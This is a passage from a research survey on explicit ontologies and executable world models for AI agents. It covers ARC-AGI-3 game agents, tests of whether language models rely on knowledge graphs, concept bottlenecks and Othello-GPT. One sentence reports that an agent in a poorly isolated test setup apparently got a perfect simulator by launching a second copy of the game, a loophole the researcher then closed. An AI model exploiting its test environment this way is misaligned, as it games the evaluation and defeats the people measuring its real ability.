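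OntoAct's advantage is less consistent outside the factories. Its average score over seven altered versions of Mars was 15.9 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for the best baseline. When the designers changed the terrain, survival rules and task requirements together, every method scored below 2 percent. On ALFWorld, OntoAct completed 98.5 percent of tasks, compared with 96.3 percent for WALL-E, which checks actions against rules written as code.

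Poorly learned rules can also be worse than none. On Mars, a method called NeSyC learned conditions so strict that they blocked its planning, and the agent spent much of its time waiting. It averaged 0.9 percent, while ReAct, with no learned rules, averaged 8 percent.

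## What is gained by adding executable rules of change?

A PDDL rule lists a few facts that must hold and a few that change. This format is a poor fit for some worlds, such as one where a block slides until something stops it or a gate opens on every second press of a button. A loop or a counter handles such cases easily, so several recent agents write their transition function as ordinary Python code, which is called a *programmatic world model*.

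WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, learns such a program from experience. The agent acts and records each transition, and a language model writes code to reproduce the records. If the code gets a transition wrong, the language model revises the code. A planner then searches the program for actions that lead to a reward. But WorldCoder's input already identifies the objects. In a task with a key and a locked door, for example, the input names both and gives their positions, so WorldCoder only has to learn the rules. An agent that sees only pixels also has to decide what the objects are, and it may need to revise that ontology as well as its rules.

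### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that puts agents in this position. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click any cell. The player is not told the goal, the rules or what the keys do. The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

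The score rewards players who need few actions. If a typical successful first-time player finished a level in *h* actions and the agent took *a*, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that takes 100 actions to finish a level that a person finished in 10 scores 1 percent for that level. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent.

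Only moves in the game count, so an agent can think or run code for as long as it likes. This makes a simulator very valuable. In an early, poorly isolated version of the tests behind Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), one agent appears to have obtained a perfect simulator by starting a second copy of the game. Rodionov closed that loophole. Without it, an agent has to build its simulator from the moves it has already played.

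### How OPINE-World learns a game

*OPINE-WORLD* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extends WorldCoder's loop to games whose objects are unknown. One language-model agent plays while another writes the code. The paper's running example is ft09, a game of coloured tiles. Clicking a tile changes it to the next colour, and nearby goal squares show which colour each tile should have. On level 6, a click also changes the tile above.

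The coding agent first writes a program that turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with an identity, a type, and properties such as position and colour. The program also matches objects between frames, so a tile that turns from red to blue is still treated as the same tile. Working with objects leaves far fewer actions to consider, because only one click per tile matters out of the 4,096 that the screen of ft09 allows.

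The playing agent keeps its hypotheses in plain English. For example, it noted that on levels of the game ft09 with three colours, "gray may be a neutral target". A half-formed idea like this is hard to express in code, which has to return a definite answer.

Alongside the notes, the system counts what each action does to each type of object in each context. The games contain no randomness. If the same action on the same type has mixed results, the ontology is probably missing a distinction. Suppose a player's piece moved right on six of ten attempts and stayed put on four. The system scores a group of cases by

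uncertainty = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (number of cases + 1)

For all ten attempts, this gives 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. If the agent adds the property "wall on the right", the cases split into six moves and four blocked attempts, with scores of 0.14 and 0.20. Further consistent cases bring both scores closer to zero, and the agent can use its moves elsewhere. The system accepts a new property only when it makes the results clearly more predictable and enough cases support it. It also checks whether merging two types, or treating several objects as one, would explain the counts better.

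The coding agent then writes the rules of change, the goal and a planner suited to the game. In simplified form, the program for ft09 looks like this:

```python
def next_state(colour, clicked):
    new = dict(colour)
    for tile in colour:
        if tile == clicked or also_changes(clicked, tile):
            new[tile] = next_in_palette(colour[tile])
    return new

def solved(colour):
    return all(colour[t] == required_colour(t) for t in colour)
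```

The system runs the program on every transition recorded so far and returns any mismatch to the coding agent for repair. A program could pass this test by looking up the answers, so the system rejects any code that reads the file of past transitions. A separate critic reviews the code from time to time for constants that fit only one layout.

Finally, the planner searches the program for a route to the goal. The playing agent carries out the plan, compares each new frame with the prediction, and stops at the first difference.

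A simplified version of level 6 shows how the steps work together. Three red tiles stand in a column, and each click switches a tile between red and blue. The target, from top to bottom, is blue, red, blue. The agent's program still contains the rule that a click changes only the clicked tile, so the planner returns a plan to click the top tile and then the bottom one.

| Click | Predicted colours | Actual colours |
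|---|---|---|
| top | blue, red, red | blue, red, red |
| bottom | blue, red, blue | blue, blue, blue |

The first click reveals no error because the top tile has nothing above it. The second click also changes the middle tile, which the agent did not predict. The coding agent adds the rule that a click also changes the tile above and checks it against all earlier moves. The planner then finds a new route, clicking the middle tile and then the top one, which completes the level in four clicks. With the right rule from the start, the agent could have finished in two by clicking the bottom tile and then the middle one. Compared with a person who needed two clicks, the agent scores 25 percent.

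Courtis and colleagues describe *goal-directed falsification*, in which a plan either wins the level or exposes an error in a rule it relied on. When the program contains no route to the goal, the agent tests the interactions whose results are most uncertain.

### What the counts add

On the 25 public games, OPINE-World scored 78.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and completed 20 games. With GPT-5.5 it scored 84.3 percent and completed 21. Courtis and colleagues report scores of 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5 on their own.

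They then removed the counts and the uncertainty scores while keeping the objects, notes, code and planner. The score with Opus 4.8 fell to 58.2 percent, and the number of completed games fell to 12. Exploring objects at random did not make up for the missing counts. After 400 actions per game, the full system had scored 66.0, the version without counts 53.0, and a version without counts that sometimes explored a random object 39.5.

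The game records suggest why the counts matter. In one game, the agent without them concluded that it had to dock several shapes onto a yellow piece. It lined them up exactly, got no reward, and recorded that the idea was false, but within about fifty moves it had docked them all again.

In the nine games where the two versions finished different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced version 449. This difference overstates the full system's advantage, because that system also completed 60 levels in those games, compared with 27, and new levels bring new effects. Per completed level, the full system discovered about 15 effects and the reduced version about 17. Better evidence is that 14.4 percent of the reduced version's action sequences were repeats, compared with 6.0 percent of the full system's. The reduced version's programs covered 96.4 percent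 of the effects it had seen, so it could write rules for what it had observed, but it often failed to make the observations it needed.

More exploration is sometimes wasteful. In the game tr87, the full system investigated uncertainties that were irrelevant to the goal. An agent often can't know in advance which uncertainties are relevant.

### Rules that belong to no single type

Programmers who start from an ontology may want to give each type its own rules, so that doors have door rules and keys have key rules. Courtis and colleagues tested this on g50t, a game with gates, pressure plates and effects that depend on earlier moves. They gave each version of the coding agent the same record of 757 moves and tested the programs it wrote on transitions from random play. They also changed the direction the game's doors slide and measured how much code had to be rewritten in each program.

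| Organisation of the rules | Unseen transitions predicted exactly (%) | Lines changed in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, guided by the counts | 83.9 | 4.8 |
| One large function | 73.2 | 314.4 |
| Separate rules for each type | 64.4 | 229.6 |

The programs with separate rules for each type made the least accurate predictions. The example of the robot and the locked door helps explain why. Unlocking involves a robot, a key, a door and a room, and the rule doesn't clearly belong to any one of them. If the rule is part of the door's code, that code must also check what the robot is holding. The more accurate programs stored the state as typed objects but let objects of different types share rules of change.

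The agent also made extra work for itself when it chose types too early. If it decides that two things are of the same kind and builds their rules around that kind, it has to take much of the program apart to correct the mistake later. A few such repairs account for much of the work that went into the type-based programs. The counts helped the agent avoid these repairs by showing which types were still in doubt.

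These results come from a single game, with five programs per version. The type-based programs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The reduction in repairs also nearly disappeared when a new level introduced new mechanics. The full system then changed 108 lines on average, compared with 116 for the single large function and 146 for the type-based programs.

The plain-language notes seem to help with revision too. In g50t, the agent's first rule was that pressing a plate opened a gate permanently. On a later level it pressed a plate twice, and the gate moved back. The notes recorded that the earlier levels had been consistent with either rule, because the agent had not pressed a plate twice in them. Code alone would have recorded the new rule but not the reason for it. On five games, with Opus 4.8 at a low reasoning setting, the system averaged 55.8 percent with its notes,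 37.7 percent with only comments in the code, and 17.2 percent with neither. Each average comes from one run per game, and the version with only comments did best on ft09.

### How much of the gain comes from the ontology?

The jump from 1.5 to 78.4 percent isn't enough to answer this, partly because the two scores seem to come from different games. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions testing on the 55 semi-private games, while OPINE-World played the easier public ones. The base model also had no code to run, no replay check, no planner and no help with exploration. Courtis and colleagues don't test the system with only the typed objects removed. Removing the counts lowers the score by 20 points, which is a reasonable estimate of what tracking uncertainty by type adds, but that test keeps the objects in place.

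OPINE-World and WorldCoder are both given the objects, so comparing them does not test how well they find objects. On a tiny grid with a key and a locked door, OPINE-World's first attempt took 1.06 times the shortest possible number of moves, and WorldCoder's took 2.45 times. In a harder version, WorldCoder's planner used up 24 hours of computing time without finding a plan. OPINE-World's advantages therefore come from better exploration and planning.

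Two other designs leave out the typed objects. Rodionov gives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, templates for a transition function, a planner and a *renderer* that draws the predicted screen. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets the playing agent decide whether to have a program.

| System | Description of the state | When it writes code | Replay check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | typed objects extracted from pixels | throughout | every past transition |
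| Rodionov's first system | the agent's choice | throughout | every recorded screen |
| Tycho, best version | the agent's choice | when the playing agent asks a builder for it | available for any program it builds |

With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World scored 84.3 percent and a run of Rodionov's system scored 63.7, a result that favours typed objects. But with Opus 4.8, Tycho scored 88.5 percent on the same public games, ten points above OPINE-World with the same model. The systems differ in many ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of typed objects, but they are clearly not necessary for a high score.

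A permanent program is not necessary. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested a simpler agent with GPT-5.5 that only had to keep a written description of the game, though it could still run short scripts. It scored 58.9 percent on the public games. Most of the difference in score between the bare model and OPINE-World therefore seems to come from working memory, tools and an easier set of games. The written description presumably mentions objects, so this agent may have an informal ontology, but it is not required to define fixed types and count effects by type. Such a requirement appears to help an agent of moderate ability find things it would otherwise miss.

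### When the program is worth its cost

Rodionov's follow-up adds one requirement at a time. At first the agent keeps only text. It then also keeps a program, then receives regular prompts to simplify the program, and finally gets a fixed format with a checker that compares all 4,096 cells of each predicted screen with the record. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how long the model reasons.

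| Required of the agent | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 34.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Text and program | 33.5 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 69.7 |
| The same, with simplification | 30.6 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| The same, with fixed format and checks | 39.2 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

A better model or more reasoning raises the score in every row. A program without checks doesn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score by 3 to 8 points. The checked version scored highest every time, though sometimes narrowly, and used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the text version. It adds the fixed format and the checks together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Each cell covers only one run per game.

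A program can even lower an agent's score. Rodionov suspects that agents commit too early to a wrong model and then keep refining it. In one game, the checked version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 percent, while the text version scored 90.6 percent. The checked version scored between 48 and 100 percent on that game in the other three settings, so one bad guess seems to have ruined the GPT-5.5 run.

Accurate predictions of past moves aren't enough to play well either. When Lehmann and colleagues made Tycho repair its program automatically after every failed prediction, the program reproduced recorded transitions much more accurately, but the score was 83.1 percent, compared with 88.5 percent when the playing agent asked for a program only as needed. A program may also predict the result of every move correctly and still contain the wrong goal. In a game with three cups, OPINE-World correctly predicted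 that a sequence of moves would fill all three, but the level didn't end because filling them was not the goal.

Rules of change can be written in plain language instead of code. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) had a small language model write out a game's rules this way after playing it, then use them to predict the result of each possible move. They also trained the model on whether it won. It reached success rates of 54 percent on Minesweeper, 84 percent on Sokoban and 97 percent on Frozen Lake. On Minesweeper, a version of the model that wrote no rules barely improved with training, so the written rules mattered. However, the model had to apply them correctly every time, which a program does automatically.

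### Current models without the scaffolding

By late 2026 the best models could solve the games without being given an ontology, a replay check or a planner. ARC Prize tests models in two setups, neither of which supplies these. In the Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games in the Standard setup and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. In an Adapter run that scored 98.6 percent, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

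Newer models are close behind or slightly ahead. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. The page doesn't include the setup, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the score with the Provider Adapter. Small and open models remain far behind. For example, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8 percent.

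Scores depend heavily on the test setup, so older ones are easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored only 7.8 percent in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5* attributes this to a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In Rodionov's follow-up, the same model completed all 183 levels of the public games with only a written description.

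These models still write down something like an explicit world model. One of Astra's notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, load and direction. Other notes name each control or list the steps of a plan. But the notes evidently leave out a lot, since the score rises by 37 points when the hidden reasoning is kept as well. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened.

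For models this strong, an executable model mainly reduces the number of actions needed. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, Rodionov's text and checked versions both finished every level, but the checked one took 7,758 actions instead of 10,111. The human baseline was 17,135. Lehmann and colleagues later repeated their own comparison with four newer models, and every version averaged at least 98.7 percent. The GPT-6.2 models took fewer actions when they had a program. The Claude models did not build one unprompted, but they took fewer actions with automatic repair. The cost has also fallen sharply, from about $17,000 for OPINE-World's run with GPT-5.5 to about $31 for GPT-6.2 Sol with Tycho, which reached 100 percent on the same public games.

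## When a language model is given an explicit ontology, does it rely on it?

An agent can score higher with a graph in its prompt and still ignore what the graph contains. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. A graph that links Paris to France and France to the euro supports the right answer, but a language model can give that answer without the graph.

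A gain may also come from the form of the prompt. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a very small French language model on English tasks, with a block of French–English vocabulary "axioms" before each question. Relevant axioms raised the score by 2.3 points, and random, unrelated ones by 2.6. A graph may also help by selecting the passages of text that the model reads. In a medical system in *Structure Over Scale* (2026), the language model relied on the text that the graph selected. The system scored 0.668 when the graph only selected the passages, and 0.480 when the model received the graph's node names and triples instead of the passages.

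The direct test of whether a model relies on an ontology is to introduce errors into the graph, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the answers change to match those errors. A drop in accuracy alone is weaker evidence, because an odd graph can disrupt a model's answers even if the model doesn't rely on its contents.

### An early test with corrupted graphs

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, ran this test on systems that predate chatbots. Each system combined BERT, an early language model, with a second network that turned the relevant part of a graph into a vector. The graph was ConceptNet, which holds everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). They trained each system on the original graph, froze it, and then corrupted every edge in the graph. The table gives the accuracy of one system,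 MHGRN, on two sets of common-sense questions.

| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a system trained without a graph) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Every relation replaced with an implausible one | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Every edge redirected to a wrong entity | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
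| Graph vector set to zero | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, simple corruption eliminated the graph's benefit, so the system depended on the graph's content. On OpenBookQA, corruption barely reduced performance. The graph seemed to add 6 points there, but 4.4 of them remained when the researchers replaced its vector with zeros. Most of that gain can't have come from anything in the graph at test time, and presumably came from some difference in training.

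The trained program searched for wrong relations that would keep accuracy high. In one question, a man decided not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The original graph linked "print" to "handwritten" as an antonym, and the program changed the relation to "not desires". Raman and colleagues conclude that such systems do not use a graph as a person would. Because the program was looking for harmless corruptions, finding them does not show that they are typical.

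The same paper tested two film recommendation systems. Swapping relations between the graph's edges did not change either system's score, but deleting nearly all the edges lowered both scores below that of a version with no graph. The systems used some of the graph's connections but ignored what they meant.

### Current models and the instruction to use the graph

Whether today's language models rely on an explicit ontology depends largely on what the prompt tells them to do. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Each prompt contained the right triples, another question's triples, or none. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer.

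| Triples in the prompt | Told to use only the provided facts | Allowed to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The right ones | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

When the graph is useless, models almost stop answering under the strict instruction. Under the looser one, they fall back on memory, scoring 0.551 with the wrong triples on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on the rest. The two lower figures on the right come from slightly different prompts, so the wrong triples may not explain the gap between them. GPT-5 scored a little higher with the wrong triples than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell to 0.027.

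Canedo also replaced the triples that don't lead to the answer, about half of each prompt, with unrelated ones. The score changed by only 0.003, so the models evidently relied only on the relevant facts.

The instruction can also distort an experiment's results. Canedo first gave the strict instruction only to models that received a graph, and concluded that graphs hurt performance on questions needing three or four steps. The harm disappeared when the instructions were matched, and Canedo retracted the finding.

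A system's score can rise as it relies less on the evidence it retrieves. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) removed the rule that its system must stay within the retrieved evidence, and the system's accuracy rose from 90.1 to 95.1 percent. But on 24 questions that the evidence could not answer, correct refusals fell from 24 to 4.

### When the graph and the model's memory disagree

Because an unrelated graph doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, Pham and colleagues made five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 multiple-choice questions.

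| Version | Change in the Paris example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | none | euro |
| Broken | a necessary link removed | insufficient information |
| Similar distractor | the franc added as a former currency | euro |
| Popular distractor | well-connected entities such as Berlin and the EU added | euro |
| Counterfactual | the euro replaced with the franc | franc |

A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, given the whole graph, chose the expected answer 57 percent of the time across the five versions. When a necessary link was missing, it detected this in 55 percent of cases. Pham and colleagues then added notes on which facts were most relevant. The notes helped whenever the graph supported an answer, but made the model worse at detecting missing links because the remaining facts still looked relevant. Adding a separate network to check whether the graph was sufficient raised the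 detection rate to 68 percent.

What a model learned in training can interfere even when it isn't answering a question. In *OMNIA* (2026), a language model asked only to turn 500 triples into sentences changed the meaning of 8 percent of them. The changes stopped when the prompt told it to transcribe each triple whether or not it was valid. With ordinary text, Wu and colleagues, cited by Canedo, found that models followed a retrieved passage over their own knowledge about 60 percent of the time.

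Models follow a graph much more closely when they have no competing memory. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, gave four models access to a public medical graph, which changed their exam scores by at most 3.4 points in either direction. With a graph of invented drugs and diseases, the same method raised accuracy from about 22 percent, roughly chance, to between 99 and 100. A fixed lookup with no language model also scored 100 percent on a similar set of invented facts, so such questions test access to facts more than reasoning. (Both researchers work for the company behind the graph database they used.)

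Models can sometimes answer questions about new facts without a graph. On 13 drugs approved in 2026, the models picked the right drug for a condition about 84 percent of the time without one, mostly because drug names follow conventions that reveal the class of drug. A clean test of whether models rely on the graph therefore needs names that give no hints.

Language models also read a graph differently from a planner. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tested models on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations, using short lists of facts. One edge that contradicted another by reversing it reduced the models' accuracy by 32 to 42 percent, and shuffling the facts reduced it by 5 to 25 points. The order of facts does not affect the meaning of a planner's input. Canedo found no effect of order on the Wikidata questions, so the models' sensitivity to order varies with the task.

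How much a language model relies on an explicit ontology also depends on the model. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) gave models a knowledge graph and asked them to propose solutions to 100 problems with battery materials. They measured the share of the graph's entities that appeared in each proposal. Using the real graph instead of a random one raised this share by 29 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1 for Mistral-7B.

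### The ontology as a checker

The tests so far mostly change particular facts. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) studied the ontology itself. They had agents answer questions about UniProt, a public protein database, by writing queries in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF graphs. They put the ontology in the agents' prompt and also used it to check the agents' answers.

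A checker flags queries that break the ontology's rules. For example, if only people have birth dates and no city is a person, it flags a query for Dublin's birth date. It won't flag a query that answers "Who founded Dublin?" by listing people born there, because that query uses every type correctly. But the checker will flag a good query for Dublin's population if the ontology has no term for population.

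The researchers compared three kinds of ontology. Experts wrote the *curated* one, which UniProt publishes. A program made the *data-derived* one by recording which types and relations occur together at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the others from a similar summary of the data. For three of these, the researchers masked the names in the summary so that the model could not easily recall the published ontology.

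Seven models produced 3,383 answers that included a query the programs could check. Agents rarely make some kinds of error, so the researchers also inserted 9,753 errors into correct queries.

| Check | Agents' wrong answers caught | Agents' correct answers flagged | Planted faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any empty result | 2.5 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Curated | 18.9 | 16.8 | 60.1 | 15.0 |
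| Data-derived | 8.2 | 3.5 | 75.6 | 9.7 |
| Model-written, masked names | 5.0 | 1.8 | 55–56 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Model-written, real names, draft 1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 54.5 | 1.2 |
| The same, draft 2 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 57.1 | 6.3 |
| The same, draft 3 | 43.4 | 24.3 | 69.6 | 29.4 |

The curated ontology flagged more correct answers than the data-derived one and the masked model-written ones. One unmasked draft flagged even more, so model-written ontologies don't reliably avoid flagging correct answers. Of the agents' answers that the curated ontology flagged, 17.1 percent were wrong, compared with 15.5 percent expected from random flags, a difference that could easily be chance. On harder questions written by people, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 12 percent right, the curated check beat random flags by 8.7 percentage points on UniProt but did no better than chance on Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions.

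Planted faults make ontologies look much more useful than they are. Most planted faults return no results, so an agent can notice them without an ontology, while real mistakes usually return something plausible. The data-derived ontology also has an advantage in this test because it comes from the same data and cannot flag any pattern common there.

Two annotators examined 32 of the curated ontology's false alarms and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17, the query used a term that the ontology didn't declare. In the other 11, the checker reported a violation because of missing information that standard OWL reasoning would have inferred. The published ontology also contradicts its own data. For example, it declares that one property takes floating-point numbers, but all 139 of that property's values are integers.

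Checks against the curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of the 245 planted changes of meaning, such as asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. A language model acting as a judge caught all 41 it was given, because it could compare the query with the question. But when agents retried answers that such a judge had flagged, they fixed 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. When they retried answers flagged by the curated ontology check, they fixed 28 and made 5 wrong. Telling the agent which rule it had broken worked no better than asking it to check again, within the precision of the experiment.

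Accuracy was 2.1 points higher with the data-derived ontology in the prompt than with the curated one. Having an ontology mainly helped weak models. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy rose from 16 percent with no ontology to 44 percent with the curated one and 53 percent with the data-derived one, while Sonnet's stayed between 95 and 96 percent. The advantage of the data-derived ontology did not extend to Rhea.

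An unplanned comparison gives more direct evidence on whether agents rely on an ontology they are given. The curated check caught a smaller share of agents' wrong answers when they had read the curated ontology than when they had read the data-derived one, a difference of 14 percentage points. This suggests that agents do follow the rules they read, though the answers the check missed were still wrong despite following those rules.

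Agents also rely heavily on names. Replacing the names in Rhea with meaningless codes lowered accuracy without an ontology from 96 to 68 percent for Sonnet and from 92 to 30 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Renaming "fits" to "r3" in the robot's graph would similarly remove the help that a meaningful name provides.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Engineers can also build a network so that its decisions have to pass through an explicit vocabulary. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described such a design in 2020, the *concept bottleneck model*. The first part of the network, g, looks at an input x, such as a photo of a bird, and predicts a list of named concepts ĉ, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part, f, receives only this list and predicts the species ŷ:

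ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Since f never sees the photo, a person can correct a mistaken wing colour and get a new prediction. But g usually gives each concept a value between 0 and 1, and these values can carry other information, an effect researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a network has to predict whether the robot will reach the storeroom, and its only concept is "the door is locked". It might learn to output 0.98 when the door is locked and there is no key, and 0.91 when the door is locked but a key lies nearby. A reader would take both values to mean "locked", but f can use the difference to predict correctly.

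Training both parts together encourages leakage. The network then minimises a sum such as

error in ŷ + λ × error in ĉ

where λ sets the weight on getting the concepts right. The first term rewards g for passing on anything that improves the prediction. Training g on the concepts alone removes that reward, although its values may still happen to contain extra information. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, but the network may then do worse because its vocabulary lacks a word for the key. With many concepts, a jointly trained network could even use combinations of zeros and ones as a code.

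The corruption test can expose a leak. If changing 0.91 to 0.98 changes the prediction, the number represents more than whether the door is locked. A language model with a graph in its prompt has no bottleneck, because it can still use everything it learned in training.

### Reliance by construction

A classical planner has no memorized knowledge to use in place of the graph, so we know without an experiment that its plan depends on the graph.

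Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured the difference between putting a graph in a language model's prompt and having a program follow the graph. Each graph shows which steps of a question depend on the answers to other steps. In the first version, Llama-3.1-70B received the correct steps and the graph in its prompt. In the second, a program gave the model one step at a time, along with the answers that the graph marked as necessary, and combined the results of repeated attempts. The researchers compared correct graphs with flawed, model-written ones on 446 questions.

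| Use of the graph | Score, flawed graph | Score, correct graph |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 0.620 | 0.622 |
| Followed by a program | 0.599 | 0.657 |

Errors in the graph barely affected the model that read it but clearly hurt the program that computed with it. Relying on the graph can lower accuracy even when the graph is correct. Over the full set of questions, the program scored 0.691 and ordinary reasoning without a graph scored 0.680. On questions with four steps, the program scored 0.499 and ordinary reasoning scored 0.577. Liu and colleagues think that wrong intermediate answers carried over into later steps.

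Many systems depend on the ontology for only some of their decisions. OntoAct's checker can stop a forbidden action, but its language model still chooses among the permitted ones. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for how much answers depend on the graph. An answer counts as 1 if it comes entirely from running a query on the graph, 0.5 if a language model has to complete it, and 0 if it comes from the model's memory.

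Even an answer with a full score could be false, because the graph may contain false triples or, like the ontology with no term for latches, leave out something that matters. The guarantee also doesn't cover the steps before and after the computation. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), which answers questions with fixed queries, depends on someone choosing the right query and evidence. In the planning systems described earlier, a language model writes the goal. If a user asks the robot to go to the storeroom but the model writes (in robot1 hall), the planner will correctly return an empty plan, because the robot is already in the hall.

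## Do networks trained on game moves build a model of the board?

A network that learns only from lists of moves in a board game receives no types, relations or rules, and is not told that a board exists. Researchers can compute the true state of the board after every move, so they can check exactly whether the network has formed a record of it. Most of this work uses Othello.

Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

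The list of moves records where discs are placed but not which ones later flip. Suppose black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White plays C6, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. Black can now play D6, but only because D5 is white, and D5 appears in neither of the earlier moves. To predict legal moves, a network has to work out these flips or find some other method that takes their place.

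### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the kind used in chatbots, on 20 million Othello games. (Three of the team later wrote the criteria for world models described earlier.) A program had generated the games by picking legal moves at random, so they contained no strategy. The network received each game as a sequence of moves, each represented by one of 60 symbols, such as "C5", with no information about which squares are neighbours. It learned to predict the next symbol.

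On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Another copy, trained without the quarter of possible games that open with C5, had an error rate of only 0.02 percent, so the network can't have been relying on memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

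| Network | Linear probe (%) | Two-layer probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on about 110,000 championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A two-layer probe might have computed the board state itself, which is the risk that control tasks guard against. The result in the first row makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same probe did badly on an untrained network given the same moves. The probe might still have finished a computation that the trained network began.

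The interventions are better evidence. To change one square, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's reading switched, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because the next layer could switch the square back. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with an equal number of the network's most probable moves, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

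On 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more striking because no training game led to those boards, so the network could not have learned which moves tend to follow them.

A network may form a record of the board partly because the work it does at one move is useful at later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training rewards the computation at each move only for predicting the next move. Probes found much less of the board in the myopic network. But that network also predicted moves less well, so its weaker board representation could result from poorer training in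 general.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes had failed on Othello-GPT because they used the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent.

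A little arithmetic explains the jump. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = m × t

A network that stores m and t separately has all the information about colour, but no weighted sum of m and t equals the product that gives colour in all four cases. A two-layer probe can compute the product, so it succeeded on the original labels. The relative labels also suit the game, since one rule about trapping "yours" between two of "mine" covers both players.

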